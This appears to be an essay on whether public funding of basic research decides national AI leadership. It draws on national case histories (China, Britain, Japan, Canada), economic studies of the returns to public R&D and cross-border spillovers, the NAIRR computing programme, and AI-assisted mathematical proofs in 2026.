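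The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, thinks the institutions matter as much as the money. Vannevar Bush expected the government to pay, universities to discover and industry to apply. SCSP's *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) says that arrangement is gone because industry now has the most advanced tools and AI is changing how people make discoveries. The Trump administration also claims Bush's legacy in the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026). The administration wants more federal money to go to research organizations outside the universities, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research*. Few people in this debate deny that basic research matters, and they disagree more about who should do it and how much the government should pay.

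### A warning about China, seven years later

In September 2019 Wang Liwei, a professor of machine perception at Peking University, made the same argument about China. He told the South China Morning Post that the country risked a catastrophic loss of competitiveness because it trailed the United States in basic AI research. He thought the next breakthrough would probably happen in America and that the technology war could cut China off from it. Hu's *China risks falling further behind the US in AI* also reported that fewer than 30 Chinese universities had AI laboratories and that 40% of China's data scientists had less than five years' experience.

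The investor Kai-Fu Lee had taken the opposite view a year earlier. DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base* describes his argument that AI had entered an "age of implementation". The big discovery, deep learning with many-layered neural networks, had already happened, so success would now depend on putting it to use.

Wang was right about the place, since OpenAI started the present boom from San Francisco when it released ChatGPT in 2022. He was also partly right about China being cut off, since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China that October. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, two years before Wang's interview. Chinese engineers could read that paper like everyone else, so a lack of access to basic research can't explain why the breakthrough happened in America. Money, computing power and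 a willingness to bet on very large models probably explain more of it.

The catastrophic loss Wang warned of didn't happen. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by months rather than years. This could support Lee's view, because Chinese companies had mastered a foreign invention. But China had also done much of what Wang wanted. Its spending on basic research in all fields rose from about 134 billion yuan in 2019 to about 250 billion in 2024, and in 2024 it overtook the United States in the Nature Index, which counts papers in prestigious scientific journals. It is therefore impossible to tell from the outcome whether Wang's warning was wrong or China avoided the danger by acting on it.

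China may also have been stronger in 2019 than Wang suggested. According to China Daily, Chinese scientists wrote 26.5% of the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2018, close to the American share of 29%. But highly cited papers are not necessarily breakthroughs. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, the scholar Huang Ping describes China as better at improving inventions (going "from 1 to 10") than at originating them ("0 to 1"). He adds that resilience may matter more than breakthroughs in the contest with the United States.

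### Britain after the Lighthill report

Britain had one of the world's leading centres of AI research at Edinburgh when the Science Research Council, the main public funder, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain but harshly criticised the work meant to connect them, especially general-purpose robots. His main objection was combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 100 billion billion after twenty, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless in a real factory.

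The council sharply reduced its support. Histories rarely give a total for the money lost and differ on whether two or three universities kept substantial AI groups. Some researchers left the country. Geoffrey Hinton, later the best-known pioneer of deep learning, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, struggled to get funding in Britain and moved to the United States.

After Britain had gone about ten years without a large national effort, the government reversed course in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japanese plans for intelligent computers. The programme covered chips and software as well as AI, and cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. Britain never regained the place it had held around 1970, although it later produced one of the leading AI companies, DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google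 in 2014. Two of DeepMind's founders had met at a London neuroscience institute that Hinton had set up with money from a private foundation.

The cut probably did some of this damage, because a small field can lose its next generation of researchers when a few grants end. But American military funders also cut AI research in the mid-1970s, so part of the British decline was part of a worldwide slump. Lighthill's technical objection was sound for the programs of his day, and more money might have paid for more programs with the same limits. British computer makers also had a small home market and struggled against American rivals, which would have limited the commercial gain from good research.

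British research continued to matter, though often in other countries. Work at Edinburgh in the 1970s helped to establish logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Japan built its largest AI project around logic programming.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build machines that could reason with large amounts of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Researchers from the big electronics companies worked together in a new institute in Tokyo and designed computers that ran logic programs on many processors at once. The project ended in 1992 and cost a little over 50 billion yen, about $400 million.

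The institute built working machines with hundreds of processors, created a programming language and an operating system for them, and trained many young engineers. But the machines didn't come close to human conversation, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run logic programs as well as the special hardware did. The ministry then gave the software away, including to foreigners.

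Japan's rivals may have gained more from the project than Japan did. Fear of Japanese leadership helped to start the Alvey programme in Britain and an American military programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Both countries could benefit without copying the Japanese machines.

The failure is weak evidence against basic research, since the project was partly a plan to build a particular kind of computer. It committed most of its money to one approach, and the later advances came from another, neural networks. Japan had strong work in that field too. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the broadcaster NHK's laboratories, designed a layered network for recognizing patterns. Yann LeCun later trained networks with a similar structure at Bell Laboratories in the United States. If the Japanese government had spread its money more widely, as Taufer and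 colleagues recommend for the United States, it might have given work like Fukushima's more support.

Even if the project had pursued the right research, either of two problems could have prevented Japanese companies from turning an early discovery into a lead. Japan's software industry was weaker than its electronics industry, and a long economic slump began as the project ended.

### Canada's long bet on neural networks

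Canada backed neural networks, the approach that succeeded. These networks learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, and most AI researchers thought little of them in the 1990s. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research groups, helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it began funding a programme he directed, which brought together researchers from several countries, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. CIFAR initially contributed well under a million dollars a year, and ordinary federal research grants supported much of the rest.

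The research led to a major scientific advance in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Much of the field switched to deep learning because of this result.

Much of the commercial gain went abroad. Google paid $44 million for the small company that Hinton and his two students had formed, and all three went to work for Google. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI in California. Montreal's Element AI, which hoped to become a national champion, sold itself to the American company ServiceNow in 2020 for a reported $230 million, less than investors had put in. In 2017, the federal government had committed 125 million Canadian dollars to a national AI strategy, mainly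 to keep and attract researchers.

Canada did keep some of the gains. Foreign companies opened laboratories in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton and paid Canadian salaries, and Cohere, which develops large language models, started in Toronto. Canada also benefited from research that American taxpayers had helped to fund, because Sutton did much of his early work on reinforcement learning in the United States before moving to the University of Alberta in 2003. There is no reliable total for either country's gains, but Canada clearly didn't become the home of the leading AI companies.

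More research money would probably not have changed that. Google had the data, the computers and the customers, while Canadian start-ups had a smaller home market and less capital. It is also unclear how much Canada's research changed the timing of deep learning. The 2012 network used American graphics chips and a huge collection of photographs that American researchers had organized. A Swiss group had already won image-recognition contests with similar methods. Without the Toronto team, a group elsewhere would probably have made the breakthrough somewhat later.

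### Necessary or sufficient?

Canada is the clearest evidence that good basic research is not enough to lead in AI, at least if leading means building the best systems or earning the most from them. It chose the right field early and spent little, but other countries built the dominant companies. Japan's experience shows that a large budget does not guarantee choosing the right field.

It is harder to settle whether basic research is necessary for leading in AI. None of these countries neglected it and led anyway, which would have been a clear counterexample. Britain lost people and momentum after its cuts, as Bush would have predicted, but AI was also in trouble elsewhere. China closed most of the gap while increasing its research spending. America's rise before Bush wrote is a more serious challenge to his warning, because it relied on European science.

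Someone had to do the research on neural networks, but not every country that wanted to lead had to pay for it. American companies made the most of Canadian work because they employed people who understood it, including some who had done it. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than Bush's: a country that wants to lead needs enough capable researchers to recognize and use a breakthrough, and it can get them by hiring as well as by funding research.

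## How large are the returns to public research, and who gets them?

Histories of single countries can suggest that research matters, but they can't show how much a country gains from spending another dollar on it. Economists have tried to measure that gain, mostly by comparing changes in American research budgets with later changes in productivity. Their estimates are high, but they measure how much richer research makes a country, while the argument about leadership is about its position relative to other countries.

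### Seventy years of American budgets

The most direct estimate comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, last revised December 2025). *The Returns to Government R&D* examines total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour, machinery and other inputs. It rises when people find better ways of doing things, so economists treat it as a rough measure of technical progress.

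A simple comparison of research spending and productivity would be misleading. Congress sometimes adds research money to a stimulus package in a recession, for example, and productivity might have recovered afterwards anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore went through the budgets of the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NSF for 1947 to 2019. They found 257 cases in which an agency's research appropriation, after inflation, rose by at least 5% in a year or fell by at least 2.5%. For each case they read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had acted.

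The economists exclude 46 funding changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims. Congress created NASA because the Soviet Union had launched a satellite, and it expanded cancer research because President Nixon had declared a "war on cancer". If productivity rises after changes like these, the business cycle is an unlikely explanation. The economists also control for earlier productivity, earlier research and the share prices of innovative industries, which should reflect what investors already expected.

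In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, the economist Matt Clancy raises a possible objection to this method. The Soviet satellite showed Americans that they were behind, but also that space technology worked. If Congress spends most when a field is about to produce results anyway, the estimate is too high for research in general. Using share prices only partly solves this problem. Sorting budget changes by motive hardly affects the results, which are similar when all the changes are included.

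When the government decides to spend more on nondefence research, productivity barely changes for several years. A clear increase appears 8 to 15 years after the decision. By then, productivity is about 0.2% higher for each 1% that the decision added to the government's research capital, which is its accumulated past research spending minus what has become obsolete.

Other effects appear sooner. The number of researchers increases after three to eight years, and the number of new science and engineering PhDs after seven or eight. Fieldhouse and Mertens explain in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, a summary for the Dallas Fed, that a professor needs roughly that long to win a grant, recruit a student and see the student through to a degree. A government that judged a research programme after one four-year term would see the cost but almost none of the productivity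 gain.

### From an elasticity to a return

Part of the 0.2% comes from other public investment. When nondefence research grows, states and cities also build more schools, roads and water systems, which raise productivity too. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract this effect and estimate that 1% more research capital directly raises productivity by about 0.11%.

To turn this into a return, they multiply the elasticity φ by yearly output Y and divide by the stock of research capital K:

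ρ = φ × Y / K

Government research capital has averaged about 6% of American output since the war, so Y / K is 1 / 0.06, or about 16.7. Multiplying this by the elasticity gives a return of 0.11 × 16.7 ≈ 1.83, or 183% a year. Unrounded figures give 185%. The paper's direct estimate, which does not use the elasticity, is 171%, with a 95% confidence interval from 107% to 222%. The reliable estimates from both methods range from about 140% to 210%.

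A return of 171% means that an extra dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to output every year for as long as it is maintained. Old findings lose their value, and at the official US depreciation rate the government has to spend 16 cents a year to maintain that dollar, which leaves a net return of 155%. If future output is also discounted at 7% a year, each dollar spent produces output worth 1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ $7.43 today. The Congressional Budget Office puts the yearly return on public infrastructure at only 12.4%.

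The return is so high partly because the stock of research capital is so small. If the stock were twice as large and the elasticity were the same, the return would be half as high. The estimate is therefore a good argument for spending more than the United States does now, but not for unlimited spending.

The estimate also depends heavily on the space race. Excluding NASA, the elasticity is still 0.11, but the confidence interval widens to between 0.08 and 0.20. In a version that also separates military from civilian research capital, the interval includes zero. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s weakens the evidence too. It would be hard to solve this with more data, because the evidence comes from a single country and the effects take a decade to appear.

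Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about a fifth of postwar business productivity growth to government research. The table gives their central estimates, on the assumption that military research contributed nothing.

| Period | Productivity growth, % a year | Percentage points from government research | Percentage points from public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
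| 1970–89 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2010–21 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

By this estimate, slower growth in government research capital explains a fifth to a quarter of the fall in productivity growth after the 1960s.

### Military research

Fieldhouse and Mertens find no lasting rise in productivity after increases in defence research. Their elasticity estimates range from −0.13 to 0.20, all with wide margins of error, so they call the result inconclusive. Military research may have no civilian benefit, or its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear.

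A smaller benefit from defence research would not be surprising, because the Pentagon keeps much of its work secret and only about 3% of American defence research money has gone to basic research, while 86% has gone to developing weapons and other systems. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates the return to defence research indirectly, using other economists' estimates of 55% for private research and 67% for all American research. If nondefence research returns 171%, defence research has to return just under 10% to be consistent with the 67% average. This result depends heavily on the nondefence figure. The defence return rises to 34% if the nondefence return is 140%, and falls to −22% if it is 210%.

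About a third of the American government's core AI research money is military, so it would be a mistake to apply the 171% to the whole AI budget.

### Which companies benefit?

Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, followed companies listed on North American stock exchanges from 1950 to 2020 to study how research reaches them, which a national average can't show. He used patents to measure how close each company's technology was to that of 17 federal agencies. A maker of solar cells, for example, is close to the Department of Energy. If an oil crisis leads Congress to give that department more research money, the solar company should gain more than a company whose patents resemble NASA's. He left out arms makers, aircraft makers and drug companies because their sales may depend directly on government demand.

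In Dyèvre's draft of June 2024, a company exposed to 1% more government-funded patents became 0.025% more productive over five years. When he used only the 47 budget changes that most clearly had political causes, the gain was 0.071%. These figures are not comparable with Fieldhouse and Mertens's 0.2%, because Dyèvre measures how a yearly flow of patents affects individual companies, while they measure how a stock of capital built up over many years affects the whole business sector.

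Dyèvre's second test compares public with private research. The US patent office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners, some of whom are more lenient than others. An agency or company that gets lenient examiners receives more patents, which exposes other companies to more of its knowledge. By this test, knowledge from publicly funded research raises other companies' productivity two to three times as much as knowledge from private research does.

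Differences between the patents may explain this. Those with public funding are more than twice as likely to draw on scientific papers, they are useful in a wider range of technologies, and small companies cite them more. This kind of knowledge is hard to keep private. That is good for the American economy as a whole, but it presumably also helps foreign companies, which Dyèvre doesn't measure.

Listed companies are also much larger than most, accounting for about 44% of American output but only 26% of jobs. Smaller companies gained more in Dyèvre's data, so he may underestimate the average benefit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. His main estimate fell from 0.17% in the abstract of the January 2024 draft to between 0.03% and 0.08% in the June abstract, possibly because he used a different measure of productivity. A footnote in the June draft still gives 0.17 for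 value added per worker.

### Does public money draw in private money?

Public research could replace private research. If the government hires the only available specialists in a field, companies have to do without them. But public research could also encourage companies to spend more on research, for instance if the government pays for a laboratory that they can use for other projects.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen tested this with data on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on more than 12,000 French firms. They too needed budget changes unrelated to an industry's prospects, so they used changes in military budgets. After the attacks of September 2001, American defence research grew quickly, which brought much more money to aerospace than to textiles. In the industry data, a 10% increase in government-funded research led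 companies to increase their own research by 5% to 6%. For American aerospace in 2002, the researchers estimate that about $3.0 billion of public money produced $1.9 billion of additional private research.

The effect on productivity was much smaller. American spending on defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which raised yearly productivity growth by only an estimated 0.005 percentage points. Clancy suspects that even this positive result may partly reflect civilian research, because countries often raise both kinds of spending together.

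This result also gives only limited support for university research, because Moretti and colleagues count only the government money that companies themselves spend on research. When they added government money for universities and public laboratories, it had no significant effect on companies' own research. But they looked at private spending one year later, and basic research may take much longer to have an effect. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) studies more directly how funding for academic research spills over to nearby firms through new companies, people who change jobs and joint projects.

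Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that public research money draws in a smaller amount of private money. A dollar of nondefence research capital was followed by at most 20 cents of private research capital. A dollar of defence research capital was followed by up to 85 cents after about five years, but private research capital later fell below where it would otherwise have been. Results from the first few years may therefore overstate the benefit of defence research to companies.

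### Basic and applied research

None of these figures measures the return on basic research alone. On average, 34% of federal nondefence research spending goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research spending. This could explain why public research has the higher return, but that return is an average that also includes NASA's rockets and the NIH's clinical work.

In *Back to Basics* (2020), Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and Nicolas Serrano-Velarde separate basic research from applied research. They built a mathematical model of an economy in which companies do both and the government pays for public basic research, then fitted it to data on French companies' research spending. Part of the evidence was that companies active in many industries do more basic research, probably because they have more places to use an unexpected result.

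In the model, basic research helps more industries than applied research does, and companies ignore most of that benefit when they decide what to fund. A tax credit for all research is a poor remedy because much of the money goes to applied work, which competition already encourages. Funding public basic research and its links with companies is better. Basic and applied research also make each other more valuable, so a country with strong applied research has more to gain from basic research.

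Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to dividing a research budget, but it also depends the most on assumptions. The budget studies measure what happened after money was spent, whereas Akcigit and his co-authors calculate what would happen under policies that France didn't have, so their results depend on how accurate their model is. They also measure the welfare of one economy, not its position relative to others.

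### How much crosses the border, and how fast

Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out gains abroad, so their estimated return of 140% to 210% is for the United States only. The return to the world is probably higher. The size of the difference matters for premise 2, that enough of the gain stays in the country that pays for the research.

In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman made the classic estimate of how much a country's research benefits other countries. They studied 22 countries from 1971 to 1990 and calculated a stock of foreign research for each, giving more weight to the trading partners it imported more from. They concluded that about a quarter of the benefits of research in the seven largest rich economies went to their trading partners.

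Other economists have disputed the method. Wolfgang Keller found that randomly chosen trade partners explained productivity about as well as the real ones, which casts doubt on the idea that knowledge travels mainly through imports. When Chihwa Kao and colleagues used a different statistical technique, the effect of foreign research was no longer significant. Coe, Helpman and Alexander Hoffmaister later repeated the analysis with data up to 2004 and found the effect again, and it was larger in countries with good universities and favourable conditions for business.

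Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum arrived at a much higher figure in 1999. They used international patents to trace ideas among the five leading research economies, and found that foreign research was about two-thirds as potent as domestic research in raising a country's productivity. If five equally large countries shared ideas at that rate, then for every 100 units of benefit a country gained from its own research, the other four would gain 67 each, or 268 together. Almost three-quarters of the total benefit would go abroad. The share that goes abroad could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

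Moretti and colleagues found that when a government funds more research in one industry, companies in the same industry abroad also increase their research. For example, more American government funding for chemical research leads German chemical companies to spend more on research. If those companies compete with American ones, part of the American funding helps to create stronger rivals.

Knowledge crosses borders after a short delay. Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg found that inventors were 30% to 80% more likely to cite a patent from their own country than one from abroad, and cited it sooner. In a survey of 100 American companies in the 1980s, Edwin Mansfield found that rivals usually knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. His survey covered domestic as well as foreign rivals, and a rival that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it. Still,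 a head start of a year or a few years is short compared with the 8 to 15 years that public research takes to raise productivity.

None of these estimates, domestic or international, is specific to AI. Knowledge may spread faster in AI than it did in the industries of the 1970s, because researchers post papers online at once and some companies let anyone download their models. But companies also keep many of their best methods secret. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones doesn't show how fast knowledge spreads, because it also reflects China's own research and its shortage of chips. We can only guess whether public AI research returns more or less than 171%.

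### A high return without a higher rank

A country can earn a large return on its research without gaining on a rival, because the rival can fund research too. Suppose a research programme raises productivity by 0.2% in the country that pays for it and by 0.1% in a rival that learns from it. If only one country runs such a programme, it gains 0.1% on the other. If both do, each becomes 0.3% more productive and neither gains on the other. If one then stops, it still gains 0.1% from the other's research but falls 0.1% behind.

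A country could therefore need research to keep its position, even if the research never improves that position. This supports the central argument about what a country loses when it stops doing research. However, the argument holds only if the country that pays for the research gains more from it than its rival does. A rival with more computers, more customers or better companies may gain as much or more, as American companies did from Canadian work on neural networks. The programme could still be an excellent investment for the country that paid, since it would be richer than before.

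The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large increases in American research funding, which Congress has not fully provided. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that providing the full amount would raise productivity by 0.19% at the effect's peak and output by more than $40 billion in a single year. That gain is large for the cost, but it would hardly change America's economic position relative to China, because an economy that grows by 5% a year expands by 0.19% in two weeks.

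The budget studies average over thousands of projects, so they could hide a rare discovery that changes who leads. A method like deep learning may be worth more than all the others in its field combined. The studies also measure the productivity of the whole economy, which is closest to leadership in the sense of gaining from the use of AI. A new cancer drug, for example, raises the measured return on public research without improving a country's best AI models. The figure of 140% to 210% is therefore only indirect evidence about leadership in building the best systems.

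### Why small countries are tempted to free-ride

A country that can use foreign research for free has a reason to let others pay for it, and this reason is stronger for small countries. Suppose a project costs $10 million and creates $200 million of benefits, which countries receive in proportion to their output. A country with a quarter of the world's output gets $50 million and should pay for the project even if nobody else contributes. A country with 0.4% gets $0.8 million and would lose $9.2 million by paying for it alone.

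The small country also risks less by stopping its research. That research is a tiny part of the world's total, so the country would still have almost as much to copy. If the United States or China stopped, there would be much less for every country to copy, including the one that stopped. Consistent with this, Coe and Helpman found that productivity in most of the smaller countries responded more to foreign research than to domestic research, while the reverse was true in the largest economies.

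The temptation is weaker than in the example, because knowledge doesn't spread evenly. Keller estimated in 2002 that the benefit of research halves with every 1,200 kilometres of distance, though distance mattered less over time. A small country therefore keeps a larger share of the benefit from its own research than its share of the world economy. It also needs some researchers of its own to understand what others have found.

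Research spending varies widely among small countries. In Moretti and colleagues' data, research inside companies was about 2% of national output in Sweden, slightly more than in the United States, but only about 0.2% in Greece and Portugal. Sweden has large companies that sell all over the world, so it can earn money abroad from its discoveries. A small country without such companies has less reason to pay for discoveries rather than wait for other countries to make them.

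## Does public research still matter when companies build the leading models?

Just as small countries can leave research to others, the American government could leave AI research to American companies. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, and universities produced only one without a partner, according to Stanford HAI. American private investment in AI that year was roughly 90 times federal spending on AI research outside defence. If companies will do the research anyway, premise 3 is false and more public money would add little.

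Both figures make this objection look stronger than it is. A list of models shows who built them but leaves out whose ideas they use, so a university that publishes a new training method gets no credit when a company adopts it. Much of the private money pays for data centres, sales staff and ordinary product development. A government deciding on its next research grant needs to know what the grant would produce that companies would not.

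### Doubts about AI money, support for other science

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, the economist Scott Wallsten puts technology companies' expected AI spending in 2025 at over $300 billion and finds it unclear why the government should add to it. He supports public money for AI only where companies leave gaps. He is more troubled by the proposed cuts to other science at NSF and the NIH, because AI grew out of fields that nobody connected with it at the time. Reinforcement learning goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with rewards for animals. Paul Werbos developed a way for neural networks to learn from their errors while studying complex systems in economics at Harvard.

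These examples show that a grant's label is a poor guide to its value for AI. They are weaker evidence about how much to spend, because Wallsten chose them knowing which research had proved useful. His transformer example also counts against him. He traces the transformer to nineteenth-century psychology, but a much closer source is attention, a method that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant words in a sentence. Bengio's university group in Montreal introduced it for translation in 2014, three years before Google's paper, through AI research with public support.

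In *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, Duffy and Elbaum (2025) object to the same cuts but also want more public money for AI. They think a country gets little from better AI if it has stopped funding the chemists and biologists who would use it.

### What companies leave undone

Secrecy is the most easily documented gap in company research. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code fully open for only four, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them. Outsiders therefore find it hard to reproduce results or check safety claims, which makes public research more useful to them.

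Secrecy has an advantage, though, for a country trying to lead in AI. A method that stays inside a Californian company reaches China more slowly than a published one, so more of its value stays in the United States. But American universities and start-ups can't build on it either, which matters most if the next important idea comes from outside the leading companies, as deep learning did.

The other common reply is that companies favour work that pays soon. In advice to the White House, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls private capital essential but insufficient, because commercial incentives alone will leave some kinds of research underfunded (CNAS, 2025). *Innovation Lightbulb*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as examples of such research. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that critics have faulted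 OpenAI for giving very little of its computing power to research on keeping models aligned with what users want.

This is plausible, but forecasts of what companies will neglect have a mixed record. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, listed research areas that might not attract much private investment. Testing and privacy were on the list, but so were learning without labelled examples, autonomous systems and more general AI, which soon became central to the industry's business. Taufer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI tools often failed at simple logical reasoning and struggled with open-ended challenges. Companies' models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

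CSIS adds that public research should encourage companies to spend more on their own research, but this effect was small for civilian research in the American budget studies.

### A shortage of computing power

University researchers may have good questions but lack the computing power to study them. The share of AI supercomputing capacity controlled by public bodies fell from 60% in 2019 to less than 20% by 2025, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), which draws on an annual survey by an investment firm.

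The main American remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies. A government task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years to build it, as Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) reported. A two-year pilot began in January 2024 with $30 million of federal money. Companies contributed in kind, including $20 million in computing credits, according to the Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force Multiplier for AI Research Investments*.

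*The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how much computing the pilot offered in 2024. Its six public systems could together perform about 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, as much as roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By some estimates, Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 of these chips. Most of the public systems were also busy with other science, and AI projects received only about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in total, equivalent to about ten days of all six systems running at full speed. That was enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, once, but not GPT-4. Seven-eighths of the capacity was in a single supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024.

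Researchers wanted more than NAIRR provided. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that they had sent it over 600 requests by April 2025, and that 350 approved projects were under way. Some of the other requests were probably still under review. But only about 80% of the partners' contributions were in use, and researchers also complained about a lack of data and the work of preparing it, so more chips alone would not have met every need.

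NAIRR has since supported over 800 projects, and in September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre, led from San Diego, to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure. The pilot had been due to expire that January, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NAIRR's legal basis is still weak. Earlier attempts to write it into law failed, and FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes the latest one. A separate $100 million programme will create up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF will pay mainly for coordination and training, and expects states, universities, companies and donors to pool resources for the computers.

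Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to NAIRR. The order of magnitude is right, since the pilot cost about $15 million a year in federal money and American private investment in 2025 was about 19,000 times that. But the ratio compares a whole industry with one small programme. Universities need enough computing power for their own experiments, which doesn't require matching what companies spend on serving millions of customers.

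Modest equipment is enough for some research. Hinton's students trained the network that won the 2012 image contest on two graphics cards made for video games. More recently, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Stanford HAI attributes this result to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

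Small models can't answer every question about large ones, because findings about one may not hold for the other. Antypas describes a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets scientists examine and alter the internals of models with a trillion parameters. Universities can use it to study large models cheaply, without owning the computers. But it works only for models whose developers release those internals, so public computing power can't fully make up for companies' secrecy.

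### The $32 billion that never came

Besides a computing programme, NSCAI asked Congress to repeatedly double federal spending on AI research outside defence, from about $1 billion in 2020 to $32 billion in 2026. It warned that companies were hiring professors and graduate students away from universities and that the country was training too few specialists. Congress provided about a tenth of the money, and American companies still build the best models.

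This outcome is strong evidence that the United States didn't need $32 billion a year in public money to stay ahead until 2026, but it doesn't show that public research was useless. Federal spending still roughly tripled after 2020, and nobody can observe how large the American lead would be with the full $32 billion or with no public money. Many of the companies' senior researchers also trained at universities long before the commission reported.

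The damage from too little funding may also take longer to appear. If Congress had started to raise spending in 2022, the additional PhDs would have begun to arrive around 2029 and productivity would have risen between 2030 and 2037, going by the delays in the American budget studies. A comparison made in 2026 would have missed both effects. But the same delays weaken the commission's case for urgency, because research funding that takes eight years to raise productivity can't decide a contest that ends in five years.

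Less AI talent is moving to the United States, and China's share of the most-cited papers is growing. These may be early signs of harm, but small AI budgets are only one possible cause. Wallsten blames visa restrictions and closer scrutiny of foreign scholars for discouraging talent, and China has raised its research spending. GovExec reports that in April 2025 NSF began canceling existing grants, including some on detecting deepfakes and advancing AI. Even in 2035 it will be hard to tell how much of any American decline came from low budgets rather than these other policies.

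### When models do the research

Those delays come from a time when people did all the research. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's well-known unit-distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as general-purpose rather than trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed that summer. Two results from the autumn show more clearly what people, computers and companies each contributed.

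The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, with some quantity growing without limit. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that it can. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, involved about 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars. OpenAI announced the proof a week later.

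OpenAI owned the model, but the origin of the idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been doing closely related work and had used OpenAI's products. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the approaches appear different. OpenAI says it did not access the two researchers' data for the proof, but cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

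The second result is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, proposed in 2008. The conjecture limits when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, with speed measured by how often a machine has to consult its input. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, announced the proof on 6 November. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the company's researcher David Turturean built the research system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system used an Anthropic model that was not yet public and found a complete proof on the third day. The proof's key step was a new inequality, but the argument builds on earlier work by the mathematicians Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Turturean had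 recently finished his studies at MIT.

### People, computers or access?

Both results needed trained people, computing power and access to a strong model, and access was probably the scarcest of the three. Many mathematicians knew the two problems well. A government can afford a few million dollars for computing, since NSF's budget is about $24 million a day. But no university could rent the model that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes, because it was not for sale, and Physical Superintelligence had its model before the public did.

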